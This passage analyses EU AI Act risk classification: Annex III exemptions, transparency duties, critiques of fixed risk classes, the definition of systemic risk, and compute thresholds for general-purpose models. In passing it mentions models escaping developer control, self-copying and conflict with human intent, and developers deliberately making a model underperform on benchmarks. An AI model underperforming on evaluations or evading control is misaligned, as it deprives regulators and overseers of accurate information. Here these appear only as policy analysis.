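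It is less clear whether the exceptions require measuring risk. The article's opening sentence exempts systems that pose no "significant risk of harm". Gasiola and colleagues read this as requiring a concrete risk assessment, so a low probability of harm can take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission wrote in its draft guidelines that there is no assessment beyond the four conditions. On the Commission's reading, a tool that meets one of the conditions is exempt even if "certain risks might remain", while excellent evidence that a ranking tool is harmless would not by itself exempt it. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the final guidelines were due by the end of 2026.

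Providers decide whether they meet a condition for exemption. They must document their reasoning, show it to authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened that entry, which no longer has to include a summary of the provider's grounds, so outsiders will find it harder to spot a doubtful exemption. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter for the view that industry lobbying produced these broad exemptions.

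### Adding a use to the list

The European Commission can add, modify or remove uses in Annex III by delegated act. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, a new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

The article lists eleven criteria for judging this. Several concern the people affected: how intense the harm could be, whether it could reach many people or fall mainly on one group, whether they can opt out, and how much power the deployer has over them. Others concern the system, such as how widely organisations use it and how far it acts on its own. The Commission must also consider the size and likelihood of the benefits, and whether the outcome is easily reversible. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The article gives no weights, so two officials could apply all eleven conscientiously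 and disagree.

The restriction to eight areas is the more serious limit. Software for designing proteins, for example, doesn't seem to belong to any of them, so the Commission could not add it however much it turned out to help people make toxins. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

### Transparency duties, and everything else

Article 50 is mainly about deception. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty.

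Deployers also have duties. If they publish a deepfake, a realistic fake of a real person, place or event, they must disclose that it is artificial. If they use a legal emotion-recognition system, they must inform the people exposed to it. There are some exceptions, including for criminal investigations.

The transparency duties in Article 50 apply in addition to any others. A chatbot that also scores job applicants must meet both Article 50 and the high-risk requirements. For this reason, Gasiola and colleagues do not count transparency as a risk level, which leaves three levels instead of the usual four.

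The Act treats all remaining AI systems as posing minimal or no risk. Their providers and deployers must support AI literacy among their staff, and the Act encourages them to follow voluntary codes of conduct. This class includes video games, stock-control software and any other system whose use the legislators left out of the other classes, whether they judged it harmless or never considered it.

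### One tool in five classes

Suppose that a software company sells recruitment software built on a single language model, which stays the same throughout. Only the use changes.

| What the software does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how many applications a vacancy will attract, so that the office can plan its week | Minimal risk | It assesses no applicant and affects nobody's chances |
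| Answers applicants' questions about deadlines | Transparency duty | People must know that they are talking to AI |
| Converts CVs to one format and sorts degrees into standard categories | Listed use, but exempt | Preparatory task without any evaluation |
| Scores applicants and ranks them for interview | High-risk | It evaluates candidates and shapes the decision |
| Infers from webcam video whether new employees are bored or angry | Prohibited | Emotion inference at work |

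Sorting degrees is different from scoring people, and the European Commission's draft guidelines draw a fairly precise line between the two for software that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and necessary qualifications, and the software only turns them into text, it performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. If the software decides which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk, because a requirement such as ten years' experience already excludes people.

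Having a human review a system's output does not lower its risk class. In the Commission's example of a ranking tool, recruiters may override the results, but the ranking is still the main input to their decision and could place women or people with disabilities lower. The provider also cannot avoid the class by splitting the tool into a harmless module that reads CVs and another that scores them, because the Commission treats the modules as one system if together they influence the decision.

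A customer can also change a system's risk class. If an employer repurposes the deadline chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original company must then cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

### The case against fixed categories

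No step required anyone to measure how often the recruitment software makes mistakes. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Martin Ebers argues that important parts of the Act are for this reason not truly risk-based. Ebers supports risk-based regulation and thinks that guidelines, standards and delegated acts could repair the law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, supported the research, though Ebers describes the research as independent.

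One objection is that legislators fixed the classes in advance and with little evidence. The Commission acknowledged in its impact assessment that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. According to Ebers, it relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, rather than studying real uses. Article 7 contains criteria for adding new uses, but no official document explains how these were used to choose the original eight areas. Ebers concludes that the list is a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

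The list can also be both too broad and too narrow. Software that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III, and its provider then has to show that it qualifies for an exemption. A robot that talks to elderly people in care may escape the high-risk class if it isn't legally a medical device, even though it could affect their mental health. Ebers adds that the Act leaves out some of the most dangerous applications, such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. The omission is less serious for cars because they have their own safety laws.

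The danger can vary enormously within a risk class. Suppose two tools for ranking job applicants each wrongly reject one applicant in 100. Both are high-risk and carry the same list of duties, but a hotel that uses one for 200 applicants a year wrongs two people, while a job platform that uses the other for five million wrongs 50,000.

Ebers's other main complaint is that the Act does not weigh benefits against risks. An opaque neural network may diagnose a disease more accurately than a system whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that the accuracy justifies the opacity. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument.

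The complaint goes too far as a description of the whole Act. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider benefits, and the medical exception to the ban on emotion inference depends on a system's purpose. But both provisions apply to types of use, so the maker of an unusually beneficial ranking tool can't cite its benefits to avoid the high-risk class.

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a way to measure an AI system's risk. Levy and Perl note that the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, whereas in aviation a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They propose that an authority should set a maximum failure probability for an AI system and the range of conditions in which it must hold. A statistical test would then estimate an upper limit on the system's real failure rate, without access to its inner workings. They demonstrate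 the method on automatic braking, where failure is fairly easy to define. For a ranking tool, the hardest part would be the first step of defining a wrongful rejection.

*The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues from the opposite direction that grading by risk at all, instead of starting from people's rights, undermines the protection of those rights. Ebers partly agrees, on the grounds that an act either violates a right or doesn't, and that an average over society can hide severe harm to one person. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of Ebers's argument, because if violations of rights can't readily be measured, better measurement cannot fix the classes that exist to prevent them. Gasiola and colleagues offer a solution. Courts already rank interferences with rights by seriousness when they balance one right against another, and a regulator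 could use such a ranking without putting a figure on each harm.

### What fixed categories are good for

A company can check whether its intended use is on a list before it writes any code, but to measure the probability of harm, it might have to run simulations, go through billions of user records and trace effects far downstream. Gasiola and colleagues note that small and medium-sized companies would find these costs especially hard to absorb. Regulators would also have to check the results. The EU General Court accepted a similar argument in Amazon's case.

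Fixed categories also leave less room for risk hacking. Gasiola and colleagues point out that if a system's class depended on its record of harm, its provider would have a reason to collect as little data as possible. A provider can still describe its product's purpose in a flattering way, but an authority can compare that description with what the product does.

A system's risk class is only relatively predictable. The Commission's draft guidance on Annex III is almost 150 pages long, and it came out in May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. A company whose software writes job descriptions will probably want legal advice on whether that software is high-risk.

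Defenders can add that what the duties require depends on the system as well as its class. Article 8 ties the requirements to the system's intended purpose, and Article 9 requires the provider to identify its system's risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The hotel's ranking tool and the job platform's tool have the same duties, but the platform should need far more testing and monitoring to fulfil them. This answers much of the complaint about differences within the high-risk class.

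It does nothing for systems outside that class. The Act does not require the care robot's maker to assess the robot's risks, so there are no requirements to scale up. Fixed classes remove room for manipulation at the start, but some of it returns later because the provider usually judges for itself how much risk is acceptable, and the law sets no figure to compare that judgment against.

### Severity for whom?

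The classes mostly sort uses of AI by how badly a failure could harm an individual, either through a bad decision about them or through an injury from a product they use. Typical victims are a rejected applicant, a refused asylum seeker and a misdiagnosed patient. Gasiola and colleagues think that the Act puts severity before probability, and they find that Annex III lists only uses with severe effects.

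The number of people affected is one of the criteria in Article 7, and it helps explain why the legislators put power and water supplies on the list, but it doesn't define any class. Safety software for a gas network that serves 50,000 people is in the same class as software for one that serves three million, provided that both networks count as critical infrastructure. A tool that grades exams is in that class too. The only class above it is the prohibited practices, which are banned because of what they do to people's dignity and freedom, so the Act has no separate class for AI systems whose use could kill thousands of people in a single failure.

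## What "systemic risk" means in the Act

The Act deals with very large-scale harm mainly in its rules for general-purpose models. Only providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" must assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons. Two definitions in Article 3 determine what "with systemic risk" means.

### The definitions, clause by clause

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those at least equal to what the "most advanced" general-purpose models have shown. Article 3(65) then builds systemic risk on top of that. In the European Commission's edition, a systemic risk must:

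- be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models;
- have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
- be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

The Act's definition of systemic risk covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised model falls outside it however dangerous it is. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A weather model trained with ten times that much computation would still fail the second condition. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose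 AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model that generates proteins, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, but finds the Act ambiguous about whether biological models are general-purpose.

The words "specific to" are the hardest to interpret. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) sets out three ways to read them. On one reading, the *kind* of danger must be unique to the most advanced models. Almost nothing would then qualify, because older models can also assist cyberattacks or produce discriminatory text. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) similarly points out that OpenAI published a long list of GPT-4's risks, but most of them had already appeared in its smaller predecessors.

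Alternatively, the *level* of danger has to be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Suppose an older model gives an amateur a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a pathogen and a new one gives a 1 in 2,000 chance. The danger is then specific to the new model. If both gave a 1 in 2,000 chance, it would not be, although the new model would be just as dangerous as in the first case. On the loosest reading, the most advanced models only need to have the capability, even if weaker ones have it too. That reading would cover false statements and discrimination, which any text generator can produce.

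Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the reading based on the level of danger prevails. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted as such a capability. So the definition covers the danger that frontier models add, not a model's total danger.

A catastrophe would easily meet the condition about the EU market, since a pandemic or a long power cut would disrupt trade across the continent. Harms to rights meet it less easily. Hacker and colleagues note that large-scale discrimination violates people's dignity but may have only a diffuse effect on markets. They would read "market" broadly, as a space that the law creates partly through fundamental rights. The Act's wording gives this reading slight support, because it names harm to rights as one possible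 source of market impact.

The definition lists reach and harm as alternatives, but reach alone can't be a systemic risk, because the Act defines every risk by the probability and severity of a harm. Wide reach can turn a small harm into a significant one. The definition doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or a minimum financial loss.

The value chain runs from the model's developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use them. A dangerous ability can pass into all of those products. A model that escaped its developer's control before release would not fit this clause well, since no customer would have it yet. But the recitals suggest that such a risk could still count, because they describe systemic risks as arising along a model's entire lifecycle, and under the Commission's guidelines that lifecycle begins at the start of the main training run.

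### The examples in recital 110

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives a long list of examples, which fall roughly into two groups.

| Concern | Examples |
|---|---|
| Disasters and loss of control | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; interference with critical infrastructure; models that copy themselves or train other models; conflict with human intent |
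| Rights and democracy | Harmful bias and discrimination; disinformation; loss of privacy; effects on democratic processes; illegal or false content |

A last example, which belongs to neither group, is a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city, field of activity or community.

The legislators didn't rank these dangers. The recital covers concerns as different as engineered pandemics and biased models, and even mentions bias that puts individuals at risk. The Code later singled out four risks, most of them closer to engineered pandemics than to bias.

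According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. They are also affected by misuse, the model's autonomy and access to tools, how the provider releases it, and how easily its safeguards can be removed. This account of the risks is more detailed than the definition.

### How the category arose

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no systemic-risk category. According to Kutterer, the Commission expected suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate with the companies that built systems on them, and had mostly narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers. In the Council, where national governments negotiate, a Slovenian draft of 2021 excluded general-purpose AI and a French draft of 2022 brought it back. The governments agreed a common position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched. That position extended some high-risk requirements to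 general-purpose AI, but a provider could escape them by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms.

Parliament went much further in June 2023. It wanted developers of all foundation models (then the usual term for large general-purpose models) to identify and reduce, with the help of independent experts, foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

Spain, which chaired the Council in late 2023, proposed a compromise in which only more powerful models would face stricter duties. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* dates the breakdown to 10 November, when Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed Parliament's approach. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).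 In their joint paper, quoted by TechInformed, they argued that the risks lie in the application of AI rather than in the technology. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed their stance to pressure from domestic AI companies.

Whatever their motive, the three governments' argument matched the Act's original design, which sorts AI by use. The argument is much weaker for a danger like help with weapons, because no provider lists that as an intended purpose, so no class of uses would cover it.

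The Commission proposed a compromise that kept two levels but weakened the rules overall, and the negotiators settled the matter in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. It prevailed in that binding rules survived, but the duty to reduce risks survived only for the upper level. The name of that level was not yet settled. In the Science Media Center's *Transkript AI Act SMC Press Briefing* (2023), recorded on 7 December, a speaker called the models in it either "high impact" models or models "with systemic risk", as if the two meant the same thing.

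Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report that, under the compromise, models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would automatically count as systemic. Kutterer writes that the negotiators had debated figures from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range. A prominent paper of July 2023 had offered 10^26 as a simple example of a point where models might become sufficiently dangerous. Kutterer finds it unclear whether "high-impact" was supposed to mean the same as "sufficiently dangerous", or how the lower figure of 10^25 relates to that idea.

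The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which it says cost tens of millions of euros to train. This explanation shows where the frontier was at the time, but doesn't establish how dangerous models beyond it would be.

### Finance, platforms and catastrophe

Economists used the term "systemic risk" long before it appeared in AI law. In finance, it means the risk that the whole system breaks down, not just one part. For example, if bank A fails, bank B might fail because it had lent A money, and customers of bank C might panic and withdraw their savings. Each bank might have looked sound on its own, so regulators study the links between them.

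Article 3(65) instead ties systemic risk to the capabilities of models, which Hacker and colleagues think contradicts decades of research on the subject. They give the example of institutions using different models trained on similar data, where all the models could fail in the same way at the same moment even though none is at the frontier. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, adds that financial cascades start inside the system, while many of the risks from general-purpose models come from how those models interact with society.

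The Digital Services Act (DSA), whose 45-million-user threshold Amazon challenged, doesn't define systemic risk at all. It lists kinds of harm instead:

- illegal content;
- damage to fundamental rights;
- damage to elections, public debate and public security;
- harm to public health and minors, and gender-based violence.

Kutterer notes that the AI Act's rules for models copy the DSA's structure, with general duties for all and heavier ones for the top tier. But the DSA has no condition about the most advanced platforms or about market impact, even though both laws rest on the same treaty article.

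A 2023 study of Russian disinformation, published by the Commission, suggests a way to combine danger and reach. Under its method, the more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience needed for the risk to count as systemic. By that measure, instructions for making a pathogen could pose a systemic risk with only a handful of readers. Kutterer cautions that the method does not transfer directly to AI models, because their output isn't automatically public.

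Catastrophic risk, in the ordinary sense, depends on the size of the harm, regardless of its cause or how it spreads. It only partly overlaps with systemic risk as the Act defines it. A frontier model that discriminated against millions of people might pose a systemic risk without killing anyone. An engineered pandemic that began with a specialised biology model would be a catastrophe, but probably not a systemic risk under the Act.

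### Three test cases

The Commission would classify a frontier model as a systemic-risk model even if its safeguards blocked practically every dangerous request. Under its guidelines, safeguards help a provider fulfil its duties but are no reason to exempt the model from them. Hacker and colleagues disagree, and give a model with near-perfect safeguards as their example of one that should not count. If catastrophe is the concern, the Commission has the better argument, because thieves could copy the model and strip its safeguards. A provider exempted because of its good safeguards would also no longer have a duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

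Now take a model whose dangerous ability stays the same while newer models improve. Suppose that in 2026 it gets the top score, 80, on a test of whether it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. By 2029 the best models score 160. The older model is as dangerous as it was, but its capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models. The Commission accepts this consequence, writing in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities do not refer to a fixed level. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem" and say that models will lose their classification while their risks stay the same.

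It isn't clear how the 2026 model would lose its status, because the Act has no procedure for reviewing a model that qualified through its capabilities and later fell behind. If another company releases a model in 2029 that also scores 80, the Commission will compare it with the best models of 2029, and the company can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The model would still be presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, since that threshold doesn't change automatically. But Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and a higher one could free the company from even having to notify the Commission.

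A relative definition is defensible. In its 2024 answers, the Commission mentions "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models" as a reason the list of models may change. If defenders have used better models to fix the software flaws that an old model could find, the old model has become less dangerous. An attacker who can use the best model also gains little from an inferior one.

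Both arguments rely on facts that the definition leaves out. Better frontier models don't make anyone immune to a pathogen, and if the best models refuse dangerous requests while an older one can be freely downloaded without safeguards, an attacker will use the older one. The definition therefore tracks danger only while society's defences improve about as fast as the models do.

The definition can also cover harmless models. Some model is always the most advanced, so at least one would have "high-impact capabilities" even if every model were harmless. Carey calls the definition "recursive", and Kutterer describes this set of definitions as tautological in structure. An absolute definition would name an ability, such as giving an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon, and cover every model that has it.

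The last case is a modest model inside a messaging app with 300 million users. If each user has one conversation a day and one in 100,000 contains seriously harmful advice, the model gives such advice 3,000 times a day. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* supports including it, because a model can qualify through either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market due to its reach. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, and the number of users is one of the criteria.

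The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Older models give the same bad advice, so the provider could argue in court that the risk falls outside this definition and that its model cannot pose a systemic risk at all. The Commission could reply that the word "impact" would then add nothing to "capabilities". The Commission's argument seems stronger, but the wording allows both.

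Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk without mentioning the frontier, and then state openly which models the heavier duties cover, for instance by training compute, benchmark scores or company size. Legislators could still spare small firms or save enforcement resources without implying that the models they left out were safe.

### Is capability enough?

Lawyers can also disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough for classification, or whether the model must also pose a systemic risk. Article 51(1) supports the first reading, because a model "shall be classified" as a systemic-risk model if it meets either of two conditions, one of which is having high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 also supports this reading, on the ground that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duties apply from the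 moment the model meets that condition.

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. On their reading, the model must also pose a risk that meets every part of Article 3(65). Otherwise, the provider of a frontier model that posed no systemic risk would still have duties to reduce such risk.

Their best support is in the procedure for contesting a classification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider whose model meets the capability condition may show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. This option would be pointless if capability alone settled the question. The Commission's guidelines mostly steer providers towards arguing that their model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission's *General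 FAQ* also allows them to argue that it poses no systemic risk "for other reasons".

The same article puts the burden of proof on the provider, so the AI Office does not have to demonstrate a danger first. If the provider's arguments fall short, the Commission must reject them, and the duties apply in the meantime. The text therefore best fits an intermediate reading, in which high-impact capabilities are enough unless the provider proves an exception. Hacker and colleagues are right that capability and risk are separate questions, but they go too far if they mean that an authority must establish the risk before the duties begin. Kutterer suggests that the legislators allowed this rebuttal because so little was known about the risks of such models. Placing the burden on the provider resembles EU law on medicines.

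The exception may turn out to be very narrow. The Commission has ruled out safeguards as a ground for it, and gives no example of an argument that would succeed once a provider admits that its model is among the most advanced. A model that matched the most advanced models in most subjects, but had learned nothing about biology, chemistry or programming, might qualify.

Neither reading would reliably cover the newcomer of 2029. Even if the AI Office proved that the model helps amateurs make pathogens, it would still have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of models twice as capable.

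## How a model is classified, and how well training compute tracks danger

In practice, a developer starts by counting the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training its model will take, rather than by applying the definition of systemic risk. Above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider then has the duties for systemic-risk models unless it can persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic-risk model.

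### The 10^23 test

The lower figure comes from the European Commission's guidelines rather than the Act itself. The Commission derived it from recital 98 of the Act, under which a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) and has learned from a large amount of data. The Commission looked at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It had proposed an even lower figure in its public consultation, but then dropped several models from the comparison because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

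The test also covers what the model produces, because the Commission reasons that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and gives it more abilities than any other kind of output. Models that turn text into images or video qualify because they can produce a wide range of content.

The test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it performs many different tasks competently.

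### Counting the operations

For a standard large language model, the guidelines offer a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a developer splits the training text into. The factor of six comes from each parameter taking part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works backwards to correct the model.

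| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

The smaller model could cross the threshold at its current size if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

A provider can also calculate training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second and running at about half that speed. This comes to roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

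It is harder to decide which operations count as training compute. Recital 111 includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, and the European Commission's guidelines give the details.

| Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
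| The earlier training of any existing weights built into the model | Training a larger "parent" model from which the model learns by distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Failed experiments from which only the researchers learned something |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, for example, it has to count the cost of all 100.

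The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The provider must document its assumptions, but whether a provider near the threshold has to notify anyone depends largely on its own judgment.

### Notification and the right to contest

Suppose a company decides on 10 January to train the 405-billion-parameter model, starting in March. Article 52 gives it two weeks to notify the Commission after it knows that the model will meet the condition, so it must do so by 24 January, before training begins. The legislators thought this reasonable because a developer has to reserve its computing power in advance. If the company's estimate were below 10^25, it would still have to monitor its compute usage during training and for the rest of the model's life.

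The notification has to give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company estimated it. The company can attach arguments against the classification. The European Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't ready, and strongly advises companies to add details such as the model's size, training data and expected use of tools.

The Commission then asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one whose model used 3.8 × 10^25. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision, give the provider access to the file and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the provider learns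 of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

Under Article 52, providers must submit any arguments against classification with their notification, which often comes before the model exists. A company would then have to prove from forecasts that its model will not be unusually capable, even though it is presumably telling investors that it will be.

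The Commission's guidelines also require notification in fewer cases than Article 52 does. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission whenever its model has high-impact capabilities, however little compute it used. In the guidelines, the Commission recognises only two triggers until it adopts benchmarks by delegated act: crossing the compute threshold, and heavily modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a developer matched the most advanced models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, its model would be a systemic-risk model from that moment, with all the duties. But on the Commission's reading, the developer would not have to notify anyone, so the Commission would have to identify the model itself.

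### Designation by the Commission

Designation is meant for such cases. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. It has to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The annex, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, covers:

- the number of parameters;
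- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy;
- the model's inputs and outputs, "e.g. biological sequences";
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

The European Commission has written that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for the models inside AI agents. Otherwise, the annex assigns no weights to its criteria, so the Commission could designate one model for its reach but not another with the same scores and fewer customers.

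The annex does set a threshold for reach, which is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least that many. Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself make it a systemic-risk model, because reach is only one of several criteria. The threshold is also a poor guide to whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A writing assistant sold to 10,000 estate agents would meet it, while a model that 20 people use to design toxins would not. People who download a model's files may never register with the provider, so the count could leave out the users of an openly released model, however many there are.

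The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine. After a designation based on Annex XIII, the duties apply only from the moment the provider learns of the decision.

A provider that wants the Commission to lift an Annex XIII designation must wait six months after the decision and give reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

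The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes the year before enforcement began in August 2026, when the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them. It mentions no designation, so training compute seems to have determined how most models were classified that year.

### Firms that modify someone else's model

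Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the further training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose one. The Commission chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed limit would have been stricter for companies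 that modify large models than for those that modify small ones.

A company that passes the test by modifying an ordinary model has to document only its own changes. A company that passes it by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full duties and must notify the European Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today.

The one-third test tracks the effort put into a modification better than the danger it adds. Suppose a company fine-tunes the 405-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of virology papers and laboratory protocols. This takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the original training compute, but it could make the model considerably more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen. The guidelines leave room to treat the company as a provider anyway, because the one-third figure is indicative and the underlying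 criterion is a significant change in systemic risk. But in its *General FAQ*, the European Commission states the rule more flatly, saying that modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original training compute.

Responsibility for small modifications therefore stays mostly with the original provider, which is reasonable if that provider can anticipate them. The Commission argues that those who make large modifications should be responsible because the original provider cannot foresee what they will do. This implies that the provider should foresee what a customer could do with little compute.

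The rules can also leave a model without a responsible provider. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is over the threshold. But the original developer's model is below it, and the second company has added only 31% of the original compute, so on the indicative test neither has the duties for a systemic-risk model.

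### The case for compute

Legislators could have classified models by a more direct measure of danger, such as a test of whether a model helps people build weapons. They called compute only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, and the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy". But compute has advantages that would be hard to get from a test of danger.

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. According to Recital 111, people may discover the full range of those abilities only after release. If a law about catastrophe has to apply before serious harm first becomes possible, it needs a measure available by then.

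Training compute is also hard to dispute. Two laboratories can disagree about whether a biology test is realistic, but both can calculate compute by multiplying parameters by tokens. An authority can check the figure against invoices for chips and electricity. A developer could make its model do badly on a benchmark, or not try hard to find its best performance, more easily than it could hide the use of 10,000 chips for three weeks.

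Finally, the calculation costs almost nothing. A start-up that trains a model with 10^22 FLOP can tell in a minute that the presumption doesn't apply, and doesn't have to pay for specialist evaluations to prove the model harmless.

These advantages justify using compute to decide which providers the AI Office should look at first, but they don't show that a model below 10^25 FLOP is safe. The Act partly reflects this, since it presumes that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities but does not presume that a model below it lacks them. This makes little practical difference if no one has to notify the Commission of models below the threshold and the Commission rarely designates any of them.

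### When training gets more efficient

The number of operations a developer needs to reach a given level of ability falls as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If this continued for three years, developers could match a model that once took 10^25 FLOP with

10^25 ÷ 6^3 = 10^25 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

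That is less than half of the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. So under the indicative tests, a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover would no longer count even as an ordinary general-purpose model.

This figure is only a rough estimate. Small errors in the annual rate compound over three years, so a threefold annual gain would give 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP and a tenfold gain 10^22. Some improvements may work well only on large models, so gains measured near the frontier may not carry over to a model trained with a two-hundredth of the compute. A small model also has less room to store facts, so it may match an older model on a reasoning test but know much less about virology. General benchmarks do not directly measure the ability to do harm. Despite these doubts, 10^25 FLOP does not mark a stable level of ability, because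 even at threefold a year the required compute falls to about a twenty-seventh of the threshold in three years.

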